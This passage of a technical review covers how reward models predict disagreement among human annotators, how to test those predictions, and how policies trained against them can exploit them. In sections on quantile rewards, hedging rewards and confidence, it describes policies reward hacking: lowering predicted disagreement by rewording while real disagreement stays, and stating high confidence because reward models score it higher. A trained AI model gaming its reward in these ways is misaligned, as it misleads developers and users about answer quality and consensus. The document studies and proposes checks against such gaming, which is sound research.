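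RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, already applies this idea to style. The original responses are detailed and formatted with headings, lists and the like. A language model rewrote each one in two plainer styles, a detailed answer in plain text and a short answer. The benchmark pairs each version of a correct response with each version of the incorrect one, which gives nine combinations. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model that chose the correct response 87.6% of the time when it had the more elaborate style, 70.6% when the styles matched and 42.4% when the incorrect response was more elaborate. The rewrites were meant to keep the substance the same, so the 45-point gap between the highest and lowest figures measures how much the model relied on style.

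RM-Bench has an answer key, but disagreement doesn't, so every edited pair needs fresh votes. Suppose, for the necklace pair, that the short answer (A) gives slightly better advice and that three in ten people still choose the long one for its detail. The developer cuts the long answer to the length of the short one and keeps its weaker advice. This leaves the cue, the gift question, and removes the cause. She also rewrites the original pair as a question about kitchen scales, with the same lengths and the same gap in quality, which removes the cue and leaves the cause. All the figures in this table are invented:

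| Version | Votes for A, out of 50 | Vote share | Forecast of a model that uses length | Forecast of a model that uses the topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift question, lengths differ | 35 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Gift question, equal lengths | 46 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Kitchen question, lengths differ | 34 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Kitchen question, equal lengths | 46 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

The test compares the change in each model's forecast with the change in the vote share. Equalising the response lengths on the gift question raises the vote share by 0.22. The model that uses length raises its forecast by 0.19 and passes, while the other changes its forecast by 0.01 and fails. Changing the topic while the lengths still differ lowers the vote share by 0.02. The forecast of the model that uses length rises by 0.01, while the other model's rises by 0.21, so the other model fails again.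 The two models could not be distinguished on the original pair.

How many votes does each version need? For two versions with shares p₁ and p₂ and m votes each, the standard error of the difference is:

√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / m]

With ten votes per version, the standard error of the difference is 0.17 for a change from 0.70 to 0.92, which is too large to show much about one pair. Detecting that change four times out of five takes about 46 votes per version, so 50 is a sensible number if a single pair matters. Ten votes per version are enough for a developer who only wants the average change over 100 edited pairs, because averaging reduces the standard error to about 0.02, or slightly more if the edits vary in their effect. With four versions of each pair, this requires 4,000 votes. Different people should judge each version, since anyone who remembers the original may repeat their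 answer.

The edit must not make the two responses interchangeable, because the votes would then split evenly for a new reason. Shortening an answer may also remove a fact that some annotators wanted. If the developer drops edits that failed to change the votes as she intended, she should again use half of the votes to decide which edits to drop and the other half to score the model.

### Leaving one cause out of training

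A harder test is whether the model can recognise a kind of dispute that was absent from its training data. The developer trains one version of the reward model on everything and another without any pairs that involve, say, a large difference in length. She then compares how well the two versions identify contested pairs among those she left out. If the AUROC falls only from 0.65 to 0.62, the model has learned something about disagreement that carries over to this kind of dispute. If it falls to 0.50, what the model learned from other disputes doesn't help it recognise this kind.

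She has to choose which pairs to remove by their content, not their votes. If she removes only the contested pairs with a large difference in length, the remaining pairs with such a difference will all be ones people agreed on, and the model will learn to predict agreement from a large difference in length. She also needs a third version, trained after removing the same number of pairs at random, because any model may get worse with less data.

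Length is easy to measure, but a person has to label most other causes of disagreement. If the 100 contested MultiPref pairs that Zhang and colleagues read are typical, the full dataset contains about 1,500 contested pairs that involve verbosity and 600 that involve safety. The coders agreed only moderately about causes, so some pairs with the held-out cause would remain in the training data and make the result look better than it is.

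Failing this test is weaker evidence against the model than failing the edit test. A model could learn exactly how people differ over format and refusals and still have no basis for predicting that they differ over length. The result mainly helps the developer judge how far to trust the forecasts on a new kind of dispute.

### Predicting who takes which side

The three tests so far treat annotators as interchangeable. If a model's forecast of 0.7 on the necklace pair reflects a dispute over length, the model should also help predict that people who chose longer answers elsewhere will choose the longer one here. Testing this requires votes with annotator identifiers, which many preference datasets don't include. Ni and colleagues say that repeated votes or information about annotators may be missing for preferences between chatbot answers.

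The developer takes two annotators who voted for opposite responses on the same pair, gives the model each one's votes on other pairs, and asks which of them chose response A. A model that only detects that the pair is contested will get 50% accuracy, whatever cue it uses. A judge model can take the votes on other pairs in its prompt. An ordinary reward model doesn't accept them as input, so the developer has to train a small extra layer that combines them with the model's internal representation of the pair. In that case, the test shows whether the representation contains the cause of the dispute, though the reward score may still not use it.

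Over 1,000 such comparisons, 65% would be a pass and 51% a fail. The developer should also score a baseline that uses only how often each annotator disagrees with the majority, because a careless annotator is likely to be the dissenter on any pair. No model will come close to 100%. *Beyond Consensus* cites a study of four language tasks in which annotators contradicted their own earlier answers about 25% of the time. If people have settled views but slip often enough to produce that rate, and 70% of them favour A, a predictor given their true views would be right about 82% of the time. Most of its errors would come from pairs of people who really agree but one of whom slipped, and the rest from pairs who really disagree but both slipped.

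### Modelling annotators and groups

If a model fails, the most direct remedy is to train it to predict each annotator's vote, because learning how annotators differ then lowers its loss. The forecast for the pair is the average of the predicted votes, which the developer can weight to match her users instead of the annotators. *Beyond Consensus* distinguishes models that give each annotator a separate output from models that represent each annotator by a learned list of numbers (an embedding). Embeddings suit large annotator pools better, because a separate output needs many votes from the same person. When a dataset has only anonymous identifiers, *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators by how much they agree with one another.

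Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, tested what information about annotators is worth having. They used the toxicity ratings that also appear in several of the studies above, with five annotators per comment. Each annotator had rated 20 comments and answered questions about demographics and experiences online, such as whether toxic comments had ever targeted them. The model read these answers as text before the comment and predicted that person's rating from 0 to 4:

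| Information in addition to the comment | Error on individual ratings | Error on the variance among annotators |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 1.16 |
| Annotator identifier | 0.92 | 1.11 |
| Demographics | 0.79 | 1.01 |
| Survey answers | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Demographics and survey answers | 0.69 | 0.78 |

The error on the variance fell by a third, but the baseline was weak. A model that is given only the comment predicts the same rating for all five annotators, so it predicts no variance between them. A text model trained to predict the variance directly would have been a stronger baseline. Fewer than 9% of the distinct sets of profile answers belonged to more than one annotator, so the model may also have learned some people's rating habits from their profiles instead of learning how backgrounds affect ratings. The poor result for plain identifiers is evidence against this, although Fleisig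 and colleagues suggest that language models make better use of descriptions than of arbitrary labels.

Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, built demographics into the structure of the model. Their system, DEM-MoE, combines embeddings of the text, the annotator and the annotator's demographic groups. A routing layer then sends each combination to two or three of several small networks, called experts, whose weighted outputs give the predicted rating. They compared it with five other models, including one called Jury Learning that uses the same kinds of information without the experts:

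| Dataset | Items | Annotators | Ratings per item | Agreement (alpha) | DEM-MoE's error on individual ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 107,620 | 17,172 | 4.7 | 0.27 | Lowest in every demographic breakdown |
| Offensiveness | 1,500 | 262 | 8.7 | 0.29 | Lowest in all but race |
| Doctors' communication | 2,230 | 589 | 3.3 | 0.29 | Lowest in all but gender, where it tied |
| Politeness | 3,718 | 506 | 6.7 | 0.44 | Tied for best on gender and education |
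| Safety of chatbot replies | 350 | 123 | 123 | 0.24 | Higher than a fine-tuned Llama model's |

A fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters beat the method on the safety data, which are the closest to a reward model's task. The Llama model's average error was the lowest, at 0.63 to 0.64, compared with 0.85 to 0.89 with prompting alone. Demographics predicted the safety ratings only weakly, and the method's routing layer sent nearly everything to the same two experts.

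Averages over annotators also matter to anyone who needs p*. When Xu and colleagues compared average predictions for each item, DEM-MoE did about as well as the other leading models on toxicity, although it had predicted individual annotators' ratings better. On offensiveness and doctors' communication, its predictions matched the spread of ratings noticeably better than the other models' did. On every dataset except toxicity, at least 85% of the annotators appeared in both the training and test data, so learning individual annotators' habits may explain part of DEM-MoE's advantage.

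The researchers also tried filling gaps in the data with ratings from a language model that played people of different backgrounds. The best of four models, Llama-3.3-70B, had a lower error on three datasets than predicting each dataset's average rating. It did worse on politeness (an error of 0.93 against 0.85) and on doctors' communication (1.02 against 0.87). Adding synthetic ratings to the training data improved results on offensiveness and safety. Randomly chosen personas helped more there than carefully selected ones, so having more data of any kind may have mattered more than the demographic detail.

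Critics of group-level models say demographics explain only part of why people disagree, and the evidence supports them. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) found that adding gender, age, race and education didn't significantly improve fine-tuned language models' predictions of individual ratings, while training on a person's own annotations improved them by a fairly large margin. *Beyond Consensus* cites work in which moral values affected judgements of offensiveness more than geography or culture did, and warns against assuming that each member of a group holds its average view. For preference data, a developer would probably do better to collect 20 votes from each annotator than to ask for their age. Those votes may well show whether someone likes long answers, and collecting them avoids storing sensitive information.

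### Labelling causes and adding contrasting pairs

When annotator information is missing, the developer can instead ask people what caused each disagreement and train the model to predict both the cause and the vote share. The ten causes that Zhang and colleagues found would be a reasonable starting list. There is little evidence on how well this works. *Beyond Consensus* reviewed more than 110 works and found few that model features of the text or the task as sources of disagreement. A model trained to name the cause also may not base its forecast on that cause.

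Training on contrasting pairs is a more direct way to keep the forecast from relying on the topic. The developer adds edited versions like those in the necklace table to the training data, with their new votes, so that the topic no longer predicts disagreement. The closest supporting work is about predicting which response is better. Wang and colleagues describe a proof by Moya and colleagues (2026) that, in a simplified model, adding pairs of equal quality that differ only in a misleading feature makes preference training less vulnerable to that feature. When predicting disagreement, the developer shouldn't assume that such a pair is a tie, since people may be divided over the feature she changed. She should train on the votes and keep some edited pairs for testing, preferably ones with a different kind of edit.

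### Reweighting the training data

Writing and annotating new pairs is expensive, so it would be convenient to get the same effect by changing how much each existing pair counts. Wang, Donoway and Murfet did this for the style bias described above. They sampled many sets of model weights close to those of the trained reward model and recorded the loss on each training pair and on each part of RM-Bench. If the samples with a lower loss on a certain training pair also tend to have a lower loss on the Hard part, where style favours the incorrect response, then giving that pair more weight should help there. They call this quantity a susceptibility:

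susceptibility = −covariance(benchmark loss, loss on the pair − average training loss)

They chose a target that raises the loss where style helps and lowers it where style misleads, and solved for the weights on 74,508 training pairs that should move the model in that direction. Then they trained it again from the start. A more detailed version set separate targets for five subject areas. The table shows accuracy averaged over five runs:

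| Training data | Easy (style helps) | Normal (style matched) | Hard (style misleads) | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Reweighted, one target for all subjects | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Reweighted, targets by subject | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

With the single target, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard and fell by 14.0 on Easy. The gap between them shrank from 45 points to 17, so the model depended much less on style. Accuracy with matched styles fell slightly, so the model didn't become better at judging substance. Weighting pairs by length alone, with adjustments of similar size, overcorrected and left the model more accurate on Hard than on Easy. It also lowered the score on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, more than the single target did.

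The single target also lowered Easy accuracy by 44.1 points on safety prompts that a model should answer. The researchers traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a short refusal had lost to a much longer answer. The method had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs. Restoring their weights to 1 shrank the drop to 13.3 points without reducing the gain on Hard. The longer answers in these pairs really were better, so correcting for length had also removed some of the information about quality.

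The weights worked about as well on smaller and larger models of the same family, raising Hard accuracy by 16.0 and 13.6 points, but they raised it by only 2.8 points on a Llama model. Calculating them took about 2,000 hours on current data-centre GPUs. The researchers used RM-Bench both to set the target and to measure success, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither benchmark is an independent test.

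The study used the method to predict which response is better, and nobody seems to have used it to predict disagreement. In principle, a developer could set the target using the loss on edited pairs that have human votes, but she would have to change how the pairs are weighted. The weights in the study depend on which response won, and the researchers swapped the winner and loser for the 5.3% of pairs whose weight was negative. This changes the vote shares that the model learns. If seven of ten similar pairs went to the short answer and each of those seven counts 1.5 times, the learned share rises from 0.7 to about 0.78. If she instead gave each pair a single positive weight and trained on its soft label, the best forecast for that pair would still be its vote share.

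### When a model passes

A judge model might pass less formal checks just by giving a good explanation. It may write that people will disagree about the necklace answers because of their length, while its forecast depends on the topic. *Beyond Consensus* notes that researchers rarely check the explanations of disagreement models against what annotators actually do. The edit test can do this. If the stated reason is length, the developer makes the answers equally long, collects votes and sees whether the forecast changes with the votes. If the explanation doesn't predict the effect of the edit, it isn't evidence about the forecast.

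A reward model may pass the edit test by relying on a subtler cue. Longer answers tend to have more headings and lists, so a model that seems to respond to length may be responding to format. An effect of length can also look like an effect of format. In *Patterning in Practice*, the weights appeared to count against numbered lists (a correlation of −0.075), but the correlation almost vanished among pairs of similar length (−0.006). The edits can also introduce a cue. If a language model shortened every answer on which people then agreed, the reward model may have learned to associate that model's phrasing with agreement.

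Control edits can catch the second problem. The developer has the same language model reword both responses without changing their length, topic or substance, and collects votes to confirm that people still split as before. If they do, the forecast should not change. For the first problem, she can vary format and length separately, as RM-Bench does in part. She can't vary every feature, so she should choose the next edits from cases where the forecasts differ most from fresh user votes.

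## Training a policy against predicted disagreement

A reward model can pass these tests on a fixed set of responses and still fail when a developer trains a policy against its predictions. When predicted disagreement is part of the reward, any error that raises the score will lead the policy to produce more responses on which the model makes the same error, whereas an error in a prediction that is only reported misleads the developer about one response.

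### The quantile reward

Some reward models predict a mean r and a standard deviation s for how much people value a response. Fang and colleagues combine the two into a quantile reward:

r_q = r + Φ⁻¹(q) × s

Φ⁻¹(q) is the number that a standard normal variable falls below with probability q. At the 50% quantile it is 0, so the reward is just the mean. At the 10% quantile it is −1.28, and the reward is a level that nine in ten people's opinions of the response should exceed. The following figures are invented:

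| Answer | Mean | Predicted deviation | Reward at 50% | Reward at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Bold | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.20 | 0.17 |
| Bold, reworded | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.20 | 0.94 |

People like the bold answer better on average, but the safe answer scores higher at any quantile below 37%. In the last row, rewording the bold answer has lowered its predicted deviation to 0.2, although people disagree about it as much as before. Its reward rises by 0.77 and now exceeds the safe answer's, even though one person in ten still values the bold answer below 0.17.

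At the 10% quantile, lowering the predicted standard deviation by 0.1 increases the reward as much as raising the mean by 0.13. The policy can lower the deviation by writing answers that people agree about more, as the developer intended, or by changing whatever the reward model uses to predict disagreement. The second may be easier if the reward model relies on a surface cue.

### Penalising errors and penalising disagreement

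Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a different penalty. Reinforcement learning usually includes a cost for moving the policy away from its starting point, and the KL coefficient β sets the size of that cost. They imagine an adversary who can make the distribution of rewards worse, at a cost that also depends on β, and calculate the lowest expected reward the adversary could achieve. For a normal distribution, this is:

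r − s²/(2β)

With this penalty, the safe answer beats the bold one whenever β is below 1.5. At β = 0.02, the value Fang and colleagues used for reinforcement learning, the penalties would be 1 for the safe answer and 16 for the bold one, so the difference in means would hardly matter. The penalty also depends on the scale of the rewards, which can't be inferred from votes alone. Doubling every mean and standard deviation preserves the ranking by quantile reward, but it quadruples the variance penalty and can change which response wins. Hahami and colleagues use one β for both purposes for simplicity, but allow a developer to set the two separately.

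The two approaches also differ in what the deviation is supposed to measure. Hahami and colleagues want to protect the policy from errors where the reward model has too little evidence, so their penalty needs a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Fang and colleagues want the deviation to measure how much people disagree. Disagreement over the length of the necklace answer is no reason to think the reward model is wrong about it. Conversely, a model might predict near-agreement about a response unlike anything in its training data. A developer who penalises predicted disagreement therefore still needs some protection against unfamiliar responses.

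*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) discounts the reward for both kinds of uncertainty, on the assumption that the reward may be further off when annotators disagree more. Reward hacking is when a policy earns a high reward without doing what the developer wanted. The method reduced it by up to 93.6% in small grid worlds. But the three annotators were simulated, and the method calculated their disagreement from their ratings of each action rather than predicting it. The experiments therefore don't test a policy that can lower predicted disagreement by changing its wording.

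### Rewarding hedged answers

A developer may want the opposite incentive, so that the policy acknowledges a dispute instead of avoiding it. Phan (2026), in *The Judgment Paradox*, a self-published proposal by an independent researcher, suggests a reward for this. With its two adjustable weights set to 1, the formula is:

reward = preference × (1 − u) + hedging × u

The policy's reward is (1 − u)p + uh, where p is the predicted preference for the response, u is the predicted disagreement from 0 to 1, and h is a hedging score that measures how well the response acknowledges competing views. Suppose a user asks a question with a settled answer, and u is correctly 0.1. A direct answer with p = 0.9 and h = 0 gets a reward of 0.81, while a hedged answer with p = 0.6 and h = 1 gets only 0.64. But if the hedged wording raises u to 0.8, the hedged answer's reward rises to 0.92, which is higher than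 the direct answer's.

The developer can prevent this by predicting u from the prompt alone, which the policy can't change. The prediction would then miss any disagreement that depends on the response, and it could still rely on the topic. If u is wrongly 0.8 for every medical question, a direct answer to a settled medical question earns only 0.18. The policy could then learn that medical questions require hedging without learning which ones experts dispute, as Phan warns.

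No published experiment seems to show a policy gaming a reward model's predicted disagreement by lowering or raising it while people's actual disagreement stays the same. Researchers have often observed the more general problem of policies exploiting reward models. Hahami and colleagues review experiments in which the reward model's score kept rising during training while the score from a stronger reward model diverged from it, and others in which policies became more verbose or more flattering. These results make gaming of predicted disagreement plausible, but they don't show how quickly a policy would learn it or how large the effect would be.

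### Selecting responses and training on them

Fang and colleagues tested their reward models, including the one with two anchor labels per response, in both best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning. The policy was Llama-3.2-1B, and the reward models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on MultiPref. For best-of-N, the policy generated 64 responses to each of 500 prompts, and each reward model chose the best of N responses, with N ranging from 1 to 64. They measured quality with UltraRM-13b, another reward model.

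The anchored models selected better responses than the others, and lower quantiles worked better than higher ones. Fang and colleagues conclude that penalising uncertainty makes selection more reliable. The anchors may matter because the plain mean-variance model's predicted means and deviations were strongly correlated. If the deviation were an exact linear function of the mean, subtracting a multiple of it from the mean could only preserve the ranking, reverse it or make every response tie. The anchors weakened this correlation, so the deviation could add information that the mean didn't contain.

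The researchers trained policies against the reward models on 20,000 prompts using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The plain mean-variance model and the Bradley-Terry models had performed similarly in best-of-N. But during PPO, quality soon fell with the plain mean-variance model and with the Bradley-Terry model trained on majority verdicts. Fang and colleagues attribute this decline to reward hacking. Quality remained high with the anchored models.

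One reason for the difference is that PPO can exploit an error much further than best-of-N can. Best-of-64 makes a response at most 64 times as likely as under the original policy. The optimum of the PPO objective multiplies the odds between two responses by e^(reward gap/β). At β = 0.02, the reworded bold answer's lead of 0.2 over the safe one would multiply the odds by about 22,000. Real training stops well before the optimum, and reward scales vary, but the example shows why good results in best-of-N don't guarantee good results in PPO.

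Fang and colleagues report the quantile results only for best-of-N. They don't report results for training a policy on a low quantile with PPO, which would give the policy the most opportunity to learn divisive answers with low predicted disagreement. UltraRM also gives each response a single score, which doesn't measure whether people disagreed less about the selected responses. The most successful anchors in best-of-N came from the reward model Skywork, and part of their advantage may reflect preferences that Skywork and UltraRM share.

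### Reward models favour stated confidence

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that reward models respond to how confident a response sounds. The researchers added confidence scores to responses from RewardBench and had reward models compare copies of each response that differed only in that score. The models clearly preferred a score of 7 to 10 over one of 0 to 3, whether the response was good or bad. When the researchers gave the better response low confidence and the worse one high confidence, the models chose the worse one much more often than before.

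Their first correction, PPO-M, trains the reward model further on pairs of this kind:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

"High" and "low" refer to the confidence score added to each response. The loss trains the reward model to give higher rewards for high confidence on responses that annotators chose and for low confidence on those they rejected.

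The other correction, PPO-C, adjusts the reward during training without changing the reward model. It removes the stated confidence c from the response, scores the rest to get a reward R, and compares R with a moving average of recent rewards. It then adds 0.5 × |R| × (c − 0.5) to R if R is at or above the average, and subtracts the same amount if R is below it. For example, if the average is 1, a response with R = 2 gets 2.4 if it states 90% confidence and 1.6 if it states 10%. A response with R = 0.5 gets 0.4 at 90% confidence and 0.6 at 10%.

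The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B on three sets of questions, which it answered without reasoning first. MT-Bench measures general conversational ability on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Training | SciQ ECE | CommonsenseQA ECE | TruthfulQA ECE | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.093 | 0.208 | 0.461 | 7.34 |
| PPO | 0.068 | 0.173 | 0.425 | 8.00 |
| PPO, some prompts ask for confidence | 0.096 | 0.222 | 0.548 | 7.81 |
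| PPO-M | 0.027 | 0.121 | 0.399 | 8.05 |
| PPO-C | 0.028 | 0.129 | 0.443 | 8.05 |

Ordinary PPO lowered ECE on these three datasets, so reinforcement learning doesn't always make calibration worse. Calibration got worse when a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score and the reward model was uncorrected. This fits the explanation that the policy learned to state high confidence because the reward model scored it higher. Both corrections used the same kind of prompts and had a lower ECE, and their accuracy was at most about two points below that of ordinary PPO.

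The corrections seem to have improved average calibration mainly by lowering confidence in general. On CommonsenseQA, the chance that a right answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one was 59% before reinforcement learning and 56% after either correction, so the policies were no better at identifying their mistakes.

Neither PPO-C nor PPO-M is a proper scoring rule. If a response has a 70% chance of earning an above-average reward, and R is about the same size either way, the expected PPO-C adjustment is 0.2 × |R| × (c − 0.5). This is highest at c = 1, so the policy does best by stating full confidence. PPO-M has a similar fault, because a reward model trained on votes will give higher rewards for high confidence on any response that most annotators choose. A developer could instead subtract a small multiple of (c − z)² from the reward, where z is 1 for an above-average reward and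 0 otherwise. The policy would then do best by stating a confidence of 0.7. The multiple has to be small for the same reason that λ does when a model chooses its own answer.

These experiments used numerical confidence and questions with known answers, so they don't show whether reward models also penalise a response for saying that people disagree. If reward models do, the policy will learn to present contested questions as settled unless the developer corrects the bias.

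### Whether reinforcement learning suits contested items

Phan argues that it suits them badly, because preference collapse can occur even when the reward model is calibrated.

How far this happens depends partly on β. Suppose the policy initially gives the short and long necklace answers equally often, and a calibrated Bradley-Terry model gives the short one a margin of 0.85. At β = 1, the optimal policy gives the short answer 70% of the time, which matches the vote share. At β = 0.1, that rises to 99.98%. A larger β preserves more variety but also limits what the policy can learn about clear differences in quality.

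Variety doesn't fully answer Phan's objection, because a user who asks once gets one answer and no sign that others would prefer a different one. Reinforcement learning could teach the policy to mention the dispute if annotators preferred responses that did. For the necklace question, a short answer that offers more detail might get votes from both sides.

Phan recommends supervised training instead, in which the policy learns to imitate example responses. Experts would explain their judgements, review each other's reasoning and describe how they would improve each response. In one example, five psychiatrists judge two replies to a user with suicidal thoughts. Three prefer the reply that puts immediate safety first, and two prefer the one that builds trust. The developer could turn each expert's view into a separate training example, or write one response that explains both positions. With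 separate examples, each user would see only one view, which is also the weakness of varied sampling. A combined response would include the disagreement in its text.

Phan has not tested the proposal and acknowledges that the policy might learn formulaic hedging or fail to generalise to new disputes. To support the proposal, Phan cites a 2025 study by Chen and others, who fine-tuned a language model on 300 examples of how to handle illogical medical requests. The model's rejection rate for similar requests about unfamiliar cancer drugs rose from 12% to 100%. This suggests that a small training set might be enough, but those requests had a correct response, whereas a contested question requires the model to describe both sides fairly.

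Li and colleagues' judge models did better with the Brier reward than with supervised training, which is compatible with Phan because judges and policies are rewarded for different things. A judge reports a probability for a fixed pair, and its reward depends on how accurate that probability is. A policy writes the response itself, and the usual reward measures how much people like that response, with no separate reward for describing their disagreement. A developer could therefore train the judge with reinforcement learning and still use supervised examples to teach the policy to discuss disputes.

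Phan's objection is also weaker when the policy states a number that developers can check against people's votes. A developer could adapt Damani and colleagues' method by having the policy state what share of people would prefer its answer to a fixed alternative, then using the Brier score to compare that share with a randomly chosen annotator's vote. This would train only the stated share, so the developer would still have to decide how the rest of the response should treat the dispute.

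### Checking the policy's own responses

Votes collected before training can't show whether the policy has learned to game the disagreement prediction. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) points out that a policy inevitably produces responses outside the reward model's training distribution as it changes, and proposes giving uncertain responses less weight in the updates. This limits the damage from errors where the reward model's estimated uncertainty is high, but a disguised divisive answer would receive a low uncertainty estimate.

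The developer therefore needs new human votes on the policy's outputs. At regular intervals, she can take a random sample of prompts and ask two people to compare the policy's current response with one from the starting model. Comparing two current responses would be less informative, because they may become so similar that people choose between them at random. If the reward model forecasts q, it predicts that the two people will disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). She then compares the average prediction with how often they actually disagree:

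| Training steps | Predicted disagreement | Observed disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 35% |
| 500 | 27% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 34% |

These figures are invented. With 400 comparisons at each stage, the standard error of the observed rate is a little over two points. The prediction has fallen by 16 points while actual disagreement has hardly changed, so the policy has probably learned to lower the prediction without reducing disagreement. If both had fallen to 18%, the drop in disagreement would have been real. She should also track the average quality of the responses, since a policy can reduce disagreement by becoming bland. If the policy is rewarded for hedging, the warning sign is predicted disagreement rising while actual disagreement stays the same.

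A quantile reward depends on the spread of opinion about a single response, so pairwise votes check it less directly. For a more direct check, the developer can ask people whether each response is acceptable and whether it is good. If the thresholds are 0 for "acceptable" and 1 for "good", the reward model predicts that 84% of people will find the reworded bold answer good and practically nobody will find it unacceptable. The actual shares are 60% and 7%. Fifty votes would usually be enough to detect the gap between 84% and 60%, and an average over many responses needs only a few votes on each.

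The developer should also collect votes on the responses whose predicted disagreement has fallen most since training began, because annotators are most likely to disagree about these more than the reward model predicts. She can add those votes to the reward model's training data, but she should keep the random sample out of it so that she can still measure the average gap. A second reward model trained on other votes can give a cheaper warning between rounds of human voting. It may miss the problem, though, because reward models can share errors, as Hahami and colleagues note. If the gap keeps growing, she should return to the last version of the policy for which predictions matched the votes, retrain the reward model, and continue from there. The new reward model may have other weaknesses, so she will need to keep collecting votes throughout training.
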